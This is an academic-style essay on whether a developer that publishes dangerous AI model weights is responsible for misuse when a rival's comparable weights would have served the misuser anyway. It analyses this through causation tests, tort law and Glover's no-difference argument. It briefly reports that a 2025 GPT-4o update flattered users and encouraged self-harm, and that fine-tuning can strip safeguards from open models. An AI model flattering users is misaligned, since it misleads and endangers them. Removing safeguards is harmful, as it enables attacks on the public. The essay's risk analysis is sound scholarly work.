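# Moral responsibility for harms that others would have made possible anyway: the case of releasing dangerous AI model weights

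## The question and the different meanings of responsibility

People and companies sometimes help bring about a harm that somebody else would have made possible without them. For example, an arms dealer might sell rifles to a regime that could have bought the same rifles elsewhere, then argue that the sale made no difference to the harm that followed. Philosophers and lawyers have long disagreed about how far, if at all, this argument reduces the dealer's responsibility. The same question now arises for companies that publish powerful AI models for anyone to download.

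Suppose a developer, A, trains a capable model and publishes its weights, the numbers set by training that determine what the model produces. A rival, B, has published or probably will publish comparable weights, which would help the same misuser about as much. Somebody then uses a published model to do grave harm. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. A tells its critics that B's weights would have served the misuser just as well. The strength of this defence may depend on what B had done and on whose weights the misuser used.

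| Case | B's comparable weights | Weights the misuser uses | If A had held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already-available | Out before A releases | A's | The misuser could have turned to B's |
| Would-follow | Not out yet, but probably coming | A's | The misuser would have had to wait for a release that might never come |
| Both-used | Out | A's and B's, either of which would have been enough | B's alone would have sufficed |
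| Not-used | Out | B's, while A's lie idle | Nothing about the harm would have changed |

The reply is plausible. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer may publish weights, so one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, the kind of model another considers too dangerous to open. But the table favours A by assuming that B's weights are comparable. In practice, someone has to estimate the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible.

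### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Anybody can download, run and modify an open-weight model. The developer usually withholds the training data and code, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer "open-weight" to the looser "open source". Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese model developer, produced the framework jointly. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls and lets customers send requests to those machines.

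That control matters because a developer can protect a model in two ways. The developer can add filters, which are separate programs that inspect the model's inputs and outputs, but a user who holds the weights can run the model without them. The developer can also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can reverse this by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples the user chooses. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make doing so burdensome.

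Removing safeguards is sometimes easy. Some researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous material, but *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites work that reversed such unlearning with fewer than 100 training examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), leaving the material out of the training data is ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added later, though it may reduce useful abilities. Tse and colleagues add that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of computing power and skill, which concentrates the danger among well-resourced misusers, although one person who removes a model's safeguards can share the altered copy with many others. Given this evidence, A can hardly claim to be surprised when its safeguards are removed.

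A also cannot take the model back. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. A hosting site can delete its copy, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but determined ones can find a copy elsewhere.

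According to Tse and colleagues, a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. This counts against A in the would-follow case. A developer that waits to see whether B releases can still publish afterwards, but one that publishes on a wrong forecast about B cannot correct the mistake.

After publication, A also can no longer monitor how its model is used. A closed provider can check who its customers are, watch for abuse and cut people off, although it sees little of what they finally do with the answers. A developer of open weights can do none of this, and cannot trace a particular misuse to its source. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tools for tracing harmful models in circulation as a research priority, on the grounds that prevention alone is not enough once weights are public. After an attack, investigators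 may be unable to tell whether the misuser ran A's model, B's model or a modified copy of either, so they may not know which of the four cases in the table above applies.

### Four questions in one word

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that nobody has settled who is responsible for the harm when people modify open-weight models for harmful purposes. The question is hard partly because several parties may alter a model and pass it on before it reaches whoever misuses it, and partly because "responsible" has more than one meaning.

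The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to show how the word "responsibility" changes meaning. *Hart on Responsibility*, a chapter on his scheme, lists the four kinds he distinguished. Role-responsibility covers the duties of a position, such as a captain's duty to look after the ship. Causal responsibility means having caused something, so a storm can have it as well as a captain. Liability-responsibility means being open to punishment, blame or a claim for damages, and capacity-responsibility means being able to understand and control one's own conduct.

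A slightly different division suits A's case better, because A's capacity is not in dispute and because "liability" covers two things that can part company. To ask whether A is responsible may be to ask any of the following:

- Did A's release cause the harm?
- Was it wrong of A to release?
- Is A to blame?
- Does A owe anybody repair or compensation?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes causal responsibility from moral responsibility. People are morally responsible, on its account, when their relation to their actions and the consequences makes it appropriate for others to hold them accountable. In *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, Sartorio points out that people cause many things that they could not have foreseen and for which nobody can sensibly judge them. Sartorio also argues that people can be responsible for things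 they did not cause, and that the intuition to the contrary is misguided. If that is right, A could be morally responsible for the harm without having caused it.

Whether releasing the weights was wrong is also a separate question from whether whoever released them deserves blame. A conscientious developer that relied on a faulty safety test, with no way of knowing about the fault, may have done the wrong thing without deserving blame.

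Responsibility for repair is harder to define than the other kinds. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, uses "consequential responsibility" for the burdens that fall on someone because of a wrongful or otherwise deficient act, such as a duty to make amends or exposure to other people's reproach. This definition excludes duties to pay that follow from nobody's wrong, such as Gardner's example of an insurer's duty to pay for storm damage. But some of the excluded duties look like repair. A driver who breaks a garden fence while swerving to avoid a child has done nothing wrong and deserves no blame, but ought to pay for the fence. Someone can also be to blame without having anything to repair, as when a drunk driver, who has plainly done wrong, gets home without hitting anyone.

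The Supreme Court of Minnesota decided a case much like that of the fence in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (1910). In November 1905 the steamship Reynolds was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm practically stopped navigation. The crew kept the ship tied to the dock, replacing each line as it broke or chafed, while wind and waves threw the hull against the dock and did 500 dollars' worth of damage. The majority accepted that the crew had shown good seamanship and that casting off would have been highly imprudent. It still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock's expense. Justice O'Brien wrote that a starving man may take what he needs without moral guilt and still owe its value once he is able to pay. Two judges dissented, arguing that a master who takes due care is not at fault, and that someone who builds a dock and contracts to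 moor ships at it accepts the risk of storms.

The ruling is a problem for A, but a limited one. It separates fault from the duty to repair harm, so a developer that proves it was right to release the weights has not yet proved that it owes the victims nothing. But the Reynolds struck the dock itself, whereas released weights do harm through a misuser, and nobody suggested that another vessel would have smashed the same dock that night.

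### Denial, justification and excuse

*A Plea for Excuses*, by the philosopher J. L. Austin (1956), gives the classic account of how people defend what they have done. Someone who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was bad, while someone who offers an excuse admits that it was bad but doesn't accept full responsibility, or any. A person who dropped a tea-tray might justify it by saying that an emotional storm was about to break out, or excuse it by saying that there was a wasp. Austin adds in a footnote that "blame" conflates disapproval of what a person did, which a justification can remove, with the judgement that the person was responsible for doing it, which an excuse can soften. Austin thinks few excuses get anybody off completely.

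A person can also deny having caused the damage, for example by saying, "The tray fell because the table gave way, and I was nowhere near it." This leaves open whether the speaker was behaving well at the time.

Not everyone draws these distinctions in the same way. Baron notes in *Excuses, Excuses* that it has been hard to agree on what separates justifications from excuses, given that both clear the person who offers them. Sissela Bok, whom Lee quotes in *Bok: Three Excuses*, counts even a claim to have had good reasons as a kind of excuse. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), an experimental study of the argument "if I don't do it, someone else will", mixes the two terms when it calls the argument the "replacement excuse" and examines whether people use it to *justify* a selfish act. People did not use the argument where a social norm marked the selfish act as immoral. Where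 there was no such norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else could step in. If Özcan and colleagues are right that developers share no standard for publishing weights, A's industry looks more like the situation without a norm, and the argument would probably tempt people there whether or not it is sound.

When A says that someone else would have released anyway, it may be denying that its weights caused the attack, since the attack would have happened without them. This relies on the but-for test, by which an act caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. A hardly needs the test in the not-used case, because the misuser did not use its weights, but in the already-available case the misuser did use them, so the denial depends entirely on the test. If the denial succeeds, it removes the most obvious ground for compensation. But if releasing the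 weights was reckless, A can still be blamed for that, as a drunk driver can be even if he gets home without hurting anyone.

A may instead be arguing that the release was justified because holding back would have protected nobody and deprived honest users of substantial benefits. Open weights let outside researchers test a model for flaws, let communities adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines. But if B's weights could replace A's for the misuser, they could probably replace them for many of the honest users too, and A's release then adds about as little good as harm. A therefore has to name some benefit that B's weights would not have supplied. Even then, A may still owe compensation if a court or a critic reasons as the majority did in *Vincent*.

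Or A may be asking for an excuse, conceding that it should have held back but pleading that B was about to publish. Gardner says that a justification gives sufficient reasons for the act itself, while an excuse gives sufficient reasons for the fear, anger or confusion out of which the person acted. On that account, B's plans can excuse A only through their effect on the people at A who made the decision, perhaps fear of losing the market or sincere confusion about whether anything still depended on them. Those people must therefore have known or believed something about B at the time. If they learned of B's plans only after the attack, A loses this excuse, though its denial of causation is as strong as before. Levy's *Excusing responsibility for the inevitable* also gives weight to what the agent knew. It accepts that inevitability does not normally excuse, but makes an exception for some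 agents who are aware of the back-up and of what it would do.

A can combine the denial of causation with either of the other defences, as lawyers do when they plead in the alternative. But it cannot consistently use both the justification and the excuse, because the justification denies that releasing the weights was wrong and the excuse admits it.

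## Causes that the harm did not need

A's denial that its weights caused the attack depends on the but-for test, under which the release was not a cause if the attack would have happened without it. Courts use the test for ordinary accidents, and in 2021 the highest court of Massachusetts decided that it also suits most cases with several alleged causes (Garmisa 2021). But the test gives odd results when something else would have caused the harm anyway, as A claims about this attack.

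### Two shooters and an idle back-up

Suppose two people, acting separately, shoot a man at the same instant, and either bullet alone would have killed him. If either person had not fired, he would still have died from the other's bullet. By the but-for test, then, neither shot caused his death, which is absurd, because nothing else killed him. This is a case of overdetermination, in which two or more causes operate and each is sufficient for the harm, so no single one was needed.

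The test also fails in cases philosophers call pre-emption, where only one of the possible causes operates. Sartorio (2003), in *The Causal and the Moral*, describes an assassin who shoots a victim while a back-up waits in reserve. Had the assassin not fired, the back-up would have, and the victim would have died in much the same way at about the same time. The assassin's shot therefore fails the but-for test, although it obviously killed the victim and the back-up did not cause the death.

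The already-available case is one of pre-emption. The misuser runs A's weights while B's sit unused on a server, so A is like the assassin, though without the assassin's intention, and B is like the back-up. "Overdetermined" is the wrong word for the attack because it suggests that both developers contributed to it.

The philosopher David Lewis tried to save the test by dividing the events into steps. Once the assassin's bullet was in the air and the back-up had not fired, the death depended on that bullet, and the bullet's flight depended on the shot. Lewis counted the shot as a cause because this chain of dependence connected it to the death. A similar chain connects A's release to the attack through the misuser's use of A's weights.

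Sartorio objects that Lewis's chains of dependence count too many things as causes. A runaway train is heading for somebody stuck on the line, and a bystander flips a switch that sends it onto a side track. The side track rejoins the main line before the place where the victim is stuck, and the train kills the victim. A chain of dependence links the flip to the death, but most people would say the flip only changed the train's route.

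Sartorio's own proposal counts against a defence A might offer, that A, like the bystander at the switch, merely changed the route of a misuser who was already on the way. The proposal requires that if an act caused an outcome, *not* doing the act would not have caused it as well. Flipping the switch and leaving it alone are on a par, since each only settles which track the train takes. Releasing the weights differs from holding them back, because if A had held back and the misuser had attacked with B's weights, nobody would list A's restraint among the causes. A also supplied the weights used in the attack, whereas the bystander supplied nothing that the train needed.

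### Looking for a set of conditions that was enough

Hart, whose sea captain illustrated the meanings of "responsibility", worked out a different approach to causation with another legal scholar, Tony Honoré. Richard Wright later developed it into the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, report that most scholars think Wright's version improves on the original. It has three steps:

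1. List the conditions that really existed when the harm came about.
2. Pick out a set of them that was enough to produce the harm.
3. Take the act out of the set. If the remaining conditions are no longer enough, the act contributed.

With the two shooters, one sufficient set contains the first shot and the man standing in its path, but not the second shot. Without the first shot, that set would not be enough to kill him. The same reasoning applies to the second shot, so both contributed to the death.

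The test can also identify contributions that were neither needed nor enough by themselves. *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (Wright 2001) discusses *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a New York case in which 26 mills discharged sewage into a creek and the combined stench made a downstream property useless. Each mill's share was trivial. If any 15 mills would have been enough to cause the harm, then each mill belongs to a set of 15 that would be too small without it, so all 26 contributed. The same reasoning would apply to a harm that builds up from small uses of many developers' models, as a wave of automated fraud might.

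Wright handles pre-emption by requiring that every condition in the set was actually present. If one fire burns a house down before a second fire arrives, the second fire's set is incomplete, because it needs a house that is still standing. In the already-available case, any set in which B's weights were enough for the attack would have to include the misuser running them, and the misuser never did. Of the two releases, therefore, only A's contributed to the attack.

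The computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, doubts that the test is as clear as it looks. He discusses a case in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison can work. Wright excludes the poison by adding the condition that Pamela be alive when it takes effect. Halpern replies that drinking the poisoned tea was already enough to guarantee that she would end up dead, from the poison or from something else. One could also keep adding conditions forever, such as that she had no immunity or that nobody gave her an antidote. Halpern objects that Wright never defines "sufficient". This objection hardly helps A when everybody knows whose weights the misuser ran, but it shows how much the test relies on already knowing how the harm came about.

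Hart and Honoré also declined to apply their test to people who merely give others an opportunity to act, a group that might include a developer. Wright drops that exception and treats the effect of the misuser's free choice as a separate question about how far legal responsibility extends.

### Writing the causes as equations

Halpern and another computer scientist, Judea Pearl, start from a model of how the harm comes about. The modeller picks variables and writes an equation for each one that depends on the others. For the already-available case, five variables are enough, each equal to 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it does not:

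- RA and RB: A releases its weights, and B releases its own.
- UA = RA: the misuser uses A's weights if A has released them.
- UB = RB × (1 − UA): the misuser uses B's weights if they are out and A's are not in use.
- H = max(UA, UB): the attack happens if the misuser uses either.

On the version of the definition that Halpern sets out, an act caused a harm if three conditions hold. First, the act and the harm both happened. Second, there is some way of setting other variables, called a contingency, under which the harm occurs with the act and does not occur without it. Third, the cause contains nothing superfluous, so "dropping a match and sneezing" does not count as the cause of a fire.

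The contingency is allowed only if the harm still occurs when we keep the contingency and the act in place and reset any of the variables on the path from the act to the harm to their actual values.

A's release passes. With no release by B (RB = 0), the attack happens if A releases and does not happen if A holds back, and resetting the variables on the path changes nothing. B's release fails the restriction. With no release by A, the attack would depend on B's release in the same way. But the misuser did not actually use B's weights, so UB was 0, and resetting UB to 0 prevents the attack, which leaves A's release as the only cause of the two.

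These verdicts depend on the causal model. If we leave out UA and UB and write H = max(RA, RB), the two releases become indistinguishable, so both count as causes. Halpern concludes that anyone who alleges pre-emption needs a variable whose value would depend on which cause produced the effect. In a shooting, it might be the side on which the bullet entered. Here it would be something like the files on the misuser's computer.

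Halpern and Pearl have revised their definition several times. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) calls their accounts by far the most influential, but mentions dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's.

### How close an act came to being decisive

So far an act either is a cause or is not. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add degrees of responsibility. The degree is 0 if the act was not a cause and 1/(k+1) if it was, where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change for the harm to depend on the act.

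If a committee of eleven passes a motion 6–5, every vote for it is decisive, so k is 0 and each of the six supporters has a degree of responsibility of 1. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) uses the example of a 10–1 vote. Four other supporters would have to switch sides before any one supporter's vote became decisive, so each has a degree of 1/5. If the vote is 11–0, five others would have to switch, and the degree is 1/6.

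Now suppose that the misuser used A's weights, but comparable weights from three rivals were also available. The attack would depend on A's release only if all three rival releases were removed, so k is 3 and A's degree of responsibility is 1/4.

That figure depends on how the modeller sets up the causal model. Chockler and Halpern consider two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. If the modeller may hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1, because the bottle would have survived without her throw. If the modeller rules this out, because Billy never misses, her degree is 1/2. Likewise, A's degree is 1 if the modeller may hold fixed the fact that the misuser did not use the rivals' weights. If the modeller instead adds a variable for the misuser's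 willingness to look for a substitute, changing that one variable makes A's release decisive, however many rivals there were, and A's degree is 1/2. The same release can therefore score 1/4, 1/2 or 1. How reasonable each contingency is depends partly on how determined the misuser was, which cannot be learned by counting rival models.

A's degree of 1/4 is not a quarter of the blame. The degrees do not have to add up to 1, since each of the six voters who win 6–5 has a degree of 1. Chockler and Halpern also leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, and accept that any moral judgement needs both. They suggest using the number to check how well a system would survive the failure of one of its parts, since it can do without a part that has a low degree. On that reading, 1/4 means that the misuser had plenty of alternatives, and does not measure how well A behaved. Halpern calls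 the formula naive and mentions 1/2^k as another candidate, which would cut A's degree to 1/8 without any change in what A did.

Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that the agent should have expected. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. That marksman's degree of responsibility is 1 and the others' is 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Now suppose A was sure that somebody would misuse its weights, but thought there was an even chance that the misuser would have one comparable rival model to fall back on. If a single back-up halves A's degree of responsibility, A's degree of blame is half of 1 plus half of 1/2, or 3/4. A court might instead go by what A ought to have known. If proper testing would have shown that B's weights were much less useful to an attacker, A's degree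 of blame would then be 1.

With a single rival, the tests give these results for the four cases:

| Case | Did the harm need A's release? | Which releases were causes (NESS, Halpern–Pearl)? | A's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already-available | No, if the misuser would have switched to B's weights | A's | 1/2, or 1 if the model may hold B's weights idle |
| Would-follow | Yes for an attack on that day; perhaps not for a similar one later | A's | 1, or 1/2 if the harm is "an attack sooner or later" |
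| Both-used | No | A's and B's | 1/2 |
| Not-used | No | B's | 0 |

Only the both-used case is overdetermined. It would arise if, for example, the misuser put the same questions to both models and got the same usable answers. In the not-used case, A caused none of the harm unless its release contributed in some other way, for example if B built its model from A's weights or the misuser practised on A's model before moving to B's.

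### Would it have been a different harm?

A critic may accept the but-for test that A relies on and argue that A's release meets it. An attack with B's weights would have happened on another day, perhaps in another city, and would have killed other people, so *this* attack would not have happened without A's release.

Almost anything passes the test if the harm is described in enough detail. A taxi driver who delayed the misuser by ten minutes becomes a cause of the attack at ten past nine, since without the delay the attack would have happened at nine. Wright remarks that a very fine-grained description of the result "begs the causal question". Halpern makes a similar point about the broken bottle. One could model "broken by Suzy's rock" and "broken by Billy's rock" as different outcomes and get the right answer, but this "borders on cheating", because the description of the effect already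 includes the cause. Sartorio also treats the victim's death as intuitively the same death whether the assassin or the back-up fires.

The critic has a better argument where the victims would have been different. Suppose that without A's release, the misuser would have waited a month and attacked another city. A woman who died in the actual attack would then be alive. Her death depended on A's release on any ordinary description of it, and telling her family that strangers would have died in her place does not answer their complaint. But the argument fails if the misuser was set on one particular target and could have switched models in an afternoon. It also doesn't show that the release made things worse overall.

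In the would-follow case, the delay matters even if the victims would have been the same. If B would have released its weights a year later, A's release took a year of life from the people who died in the attack, or more if B would have changed its plans.

### What tort law does with a spare cause

Courts have long faced these problems in tort law, under which injured people sue for damages. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis* (1920), sparks from a railway engine started a fire that merged with another of unknown origin and burned the plaintiff's property. The Minnesota Supreme Court treated the railway as a cause even though the other fire alone would have done all the damage.

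The American Law Institute, a private body whose "Restatements" summarise the law for judges, adopted this approach in section 27 of its Third Restatement of Torts. Kohn explains in *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes* that the section treats each of several acts as a factual cause if each alone would have caused the harm at the same time. That fits the both-used case, where neither A nor B could escape responsibility by pointing to the other.

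The already-available case needs more care because B's weights played no part in the harm. Wright criticised the earlier Second Restatement for a rule that applied only if each of two forces was sufficient. If one fire destroyed the house before the other arrived, the late fire was not in fact sufficient, so the rule did not apply, and under the but-for test the early fire did not count as a cause either. A developer could have exploited the same gap. Wright proposed asking only whether the defendant's own act was in fact sufficient, given the other conditions. A's release would meet that requirement if the misuser used A's weights.

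Proving causation does not settle how much a defendant must pay. *Damages* (Sebok 2024) examines a 2022 draft by the Institute on that question. The draft makes two wrongdoers liable if they cause the harm simultaneously, but leaves open the case where one of the two causes was innocent. Kohn gives the example of a woman who catches COVID-19 at lunch with two infected co-workers, only one of whom knew of the infection. In the both-used case, then, what A owes might depend on whether B's release was careless or reasonable.

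The draft also advises courts not to reduce damages because of "hypothetical events that did not occur". In the already-available case, the misuser's switch to B's weights is such an event, so under this advice it would not reduce any damages A owes.

Sebok objects to how the draft treats a second event that actually happens. Suppose a careless cyclist ends the career of a basketball player who had five years left at a million dollars a year, and a doctor's malpractice a year later would have ended it anyway. Under the draft, the cyclist owes all five million. If the later event had been a disease instead, the cyclist would owe only one million, and Sebok sees no reason for the difference. The equivalent for A would be an attack using A's weights that permanently wrecks a hospital's equipment, followed by an attack using B's weights that would have wrecked the same equipment. Under the draft,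 A would remain liable for the whole loss, provided the second attack counts as a wrong rather than bad luck.

### When nobody can tell whose weights it was

All of this assumes that someone knows which weights the misuser ran. After a real attack, it is possible that no one will know, and the law has separate doctrines for unidentified causes.

The best-known case is *Summers v. Tice*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 1948. Charles Summers was hunting quail with two companions when birdshot struck his right eye and face. Both companions had carelessly fired the same kind of shot in his direction, so he could not prove whose had hit his eye. The court left it to each companion to prove, if he could, that he had not caused the injury, because otherwise both negligent men might escape liability and leave Summers without a remedy. The court assumed that only one of them had caused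 the eye injury, so the problem was identifying him, not overdetermination.

The rule would suit a case in which only A and B had published comparable weights, both had been negligent towards the victims, and the misuser must have used one set or the other. Each would then have to prove that the misuser did not use its weights. A could not escape liability by arguing that B's weights would have served just as well, because that possibility makes it hard to identify whose weights were used.

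In practice, victims would often be unable to meet the rule's conditions. According to FindLaw's *Summers v. Tice Case Summary*, an injured person must show that no third party could have caused the injury. That is difficult if half a dozen developers have published comparable weights, and harder still if the misuser might have used a closed model. The court also reasoned that defendants are ordinarily better placed than the victim to find out who caused the injury, but a developer of open weights usually is not, because it cannot see how people use its model.

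California's Supreme Court dealt with a larger group of suspects in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). The plaintiff developed a tumour many years after her mother took DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and she could not tell which had made her mother's pills. The court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

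This doctrine, market-share liability, works best when the products are interchangeable, so A strengthens the case for applying it by insisting that its weights and B's are interchangeable. If A accounted for 60 per cent of the relevant market, it would owe 60 per cent of the damages without anyone having to show that the misuser had used its model.

The market would be much harder to define for model weights. Downloads are the obvious measure, but one person can download a model many times or pass copies on. A download also carries less risk if the model's developer left dangerous material out of the training data. DES injured many women, so over many lawsuits each company would pay for roughly the harm it had done. Payments for a single catastrophic attack would not average out in this way. If the misuser had used only B's weights, A would still pay 60 per cent of the damages and B only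 40 per cent.

A could avoid that result by proving that its weights were not involved, so the doctrine would give developers a reason to make their models traceable. But someone who can remove a model's safeguards may well be able to remove an identifying mark too, in which case the absence of A's mark would prove little.

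## The argument that a replaceable contribution does no wrong

A can admit that its weights were a cause of the attack and still deny that releasing them was wrong, on the grounds that the victims would have suffered the same attack in any case. Philosophers call this the no-difference argument. For the already-available case it has four steps:

1. If A had held back, the misuser would have carried out the same attack with B's weights.
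2. So A's release left nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been.
3. An act is wrong on account of a harm only if it leaves somebody worse off.
4. So A's release was not wrong on account of the attack.

The conclusion is fairly narrow, because A could still have done wrong for an unrelated reason, such as breaking a promise to test the model first.

### Glover's weapons scientist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but points out, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he turns it down. Glover noted that the same defence would excuse almost anything, since there is always somebody willing to work as a hired killer or run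 a gas chamber. Most people don't take the defence seriously in those cases, but he thought it very hard to refute, especially for anyone who judges acts by their consequences.

Glover separated this argument from the argument that one's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week they have scruples, so each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, yet the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the harm, which he called the principle of divisibility. The principle doesn't help with a single attack that A's weights alone made possible and B's could have made possible too.

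People often reply to the scientist by asking what would happen if everybody did the same. As Glover argued, following the philosopher David Lyons, the answer depends on how we describe what the scientist is doing. The result might be terrible if every developer published dangerous weights, but the misuser would gain little if developers did so only when comparable weights were already out. Leaving other people's behaviour out of the description can give disastrous advice. For example, a country might not survive if it disarmed alone because it would be good if all countries disarmed.

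Glover was more hopeful that side effects could give a reason to refuse. A scientist who turns the job down can look for useful research instead, whereas the other applicants probably don't choose their work by its value to society. Refusing on principle may also slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against the work without seeming hypocritical. Some side effects reinforce themselves. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls and more people sell, a pattern Glover called a spiral. A's release might start a spiral if it made publishing dangerous weights seem normal to the next developer.

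These considerations don't always outweigh the reasons for taking part. Glover imagined a scientist with no influence, a large family and hardly any chance of other work, whose refusal would achieve almost nothing. He contrasted ordinary people with Bertrand Russell, whose refusal to go along with others could have a large effect. A company that can train a leading AI model is closer to Russell's position, because competitors and governments watch what it does. The side effects therefore count more heavily against A than against most of the people Glover had in mind.

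He was less persuaded by appeals to fairness. If one person stops pushing a car uphill, the others have to push harder, but one person's failure to vote doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the paper, points out that people who care about fairness often think unfairness is bad whether or not it burdens anyone. A's release could be unfair even by Glover's stricter test, which requires a burden on others. If other developers are keeping similar models closed at some cost to their business, A may be taking customers from them. But that complaint would be theirs, and it has little to do with the victims of the attack.

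Glover thought we should accept the no-difference argument where there are no side effects to consider. He rejected the view of the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who held that a brave person may be unable to keep lies out of the world but can refuse to let them in through his own actions. Glover thought this view showed too much concern for keeping one's own hands clean at other people's expense. In his example, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, soldiers will shoot twenty prisoners unless a traveller shoots one of them himself. If the traveller refuses, nineteen people die whom he could have saved. A's restraint would harm others much less, since most honest users could turn to B's weights as easily as the misuser could. The objection that restraint is self-indulgent is therefore weak in A's case.

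Glover added, partly as a joke, that people who accept the argument should sometimes keep quiet about it, because others would apply it carelessly. A developer that has to explain its release in public cannot keep quiet about its reasoning.

### Whether the misuser would really have switched

Step 1 is a claim about what would have happened, and A will rarely be certain of it. B's model may have been worse at the task, or the misuser may have lacked the skill to adapt it. The misuser's choice is itself some evidence against A. If B's weights had been out for months and the misuser only acted once A's appeared, A's model was perhaps cheaper to run or easier to strip of its safeguards. (It may also just have been better known.)

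Even a small doubt about whether a harm would have happened anyway matters when the harm is large. Barry and Øverland, in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, discuss an example by the consequentialist philosopher Shelly Kagan. A butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25. Most customers make no difference to how many chickens die, but each has roughly a one-in-25 chance of triggering an order for 25, so each purchase causes about one expected chicken death. The same calculation applies to A. Suppose A is 95 per cent sure that the misuser would have carried out the attack with B's weights, and that the attack kills 200 people. The remaining 5 per cent amounts to ten expected deaths, which A still has to justify.

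A defender of the argument can accept this. The figure is ten deaths, far fewer than 200, because B's weights were available. So doubts about step 1 reduce what the argument can excuse, but they don't refute it. If A did know that the misuser would switch, Kagan's sum would come to zero, and Barry and Øverland think a consequentialist would then have no obvious reply. Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, also doubts that such sums can settle the matter in general, because in some cases a person has no chance of making a difference and in others the chance is negligible.

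### Worse off than what?

Steps 2 and 3 assume the comparative account of harm, under which an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. This account explains why a thief harms a millionaire who remains rich, and why a surgeon who cuts a patient open to remove a tumour does no harm overall.

Pre-emption seems to refute the argument. Because the back-up would have shot him anyway, the assassin's victim is no worse off than if the assassin had held fire, so on the comparative account the assassin did not harm him. The back-up never fired, so he did not harm the victim either. It follows that nobody harmed the man who was shot and, by step 3, that his death did not make the killing wrong, which hardly anybody can believe.

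One way to avoid this problem is to compare the victim's condition after the act with his condition before it. He was alive before the shot and dead after it, so by this test the assassin harmed him. But then a doctor whose drug slows a fatal illness would also seem to harm the patient, who is worse off after the treatment than before it.

Other philosophers drop the comparison. On a non-comparative account, an act harms someone by causing them to be in a bad state, such as pain, injury or death, whatever would have happened otherwise. This gives the right answer about the assassin, and it counts against A, since the victims of the attack are in a bad state that A's release helped to cause. It has costs of its own, though:

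- The millionaire is not in a bad state after the theft, so it is unclear how the thief harmed him.
- Being dead involves no pain, and what makes it bad to die at thirty seems to be a comparison with living longer.
- If every contribution to a bad state counts as harming, the electricity company that powered the misuser's computer harmed the victims too.

One can also keep the comparative account and reject step 3. The assassin may have wronged the victim by violating his right not to be killed, even if he didn't harm him in the comparative sense. The no-difference argument fails on this view too, because an act can be wrong because of someone's death without leaving that person worse off. But A could reply that the assassin's wrong lies mainly in his intention to kill, which A did not share. The assassin case therefore shows that step 3 is false of some acts, but not that it is false of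 an act like A's.

### Making things no worse by being there

Consequentialists have a straightforward reason to keep step 3. Frank Jackson, whom Barry and Øverland quote, wrote that "the morality of an action depends on the difference it makes". This is plausible for good outcomes. If a donor pays for an operation the hospital would have paid for anyway, the money did buy the operation, but the donor would have done more good by giving it to someone else. If unneeded contributions to good outcomes have little point, it is hard to see why unneeded contributions to bad ones should matter much.

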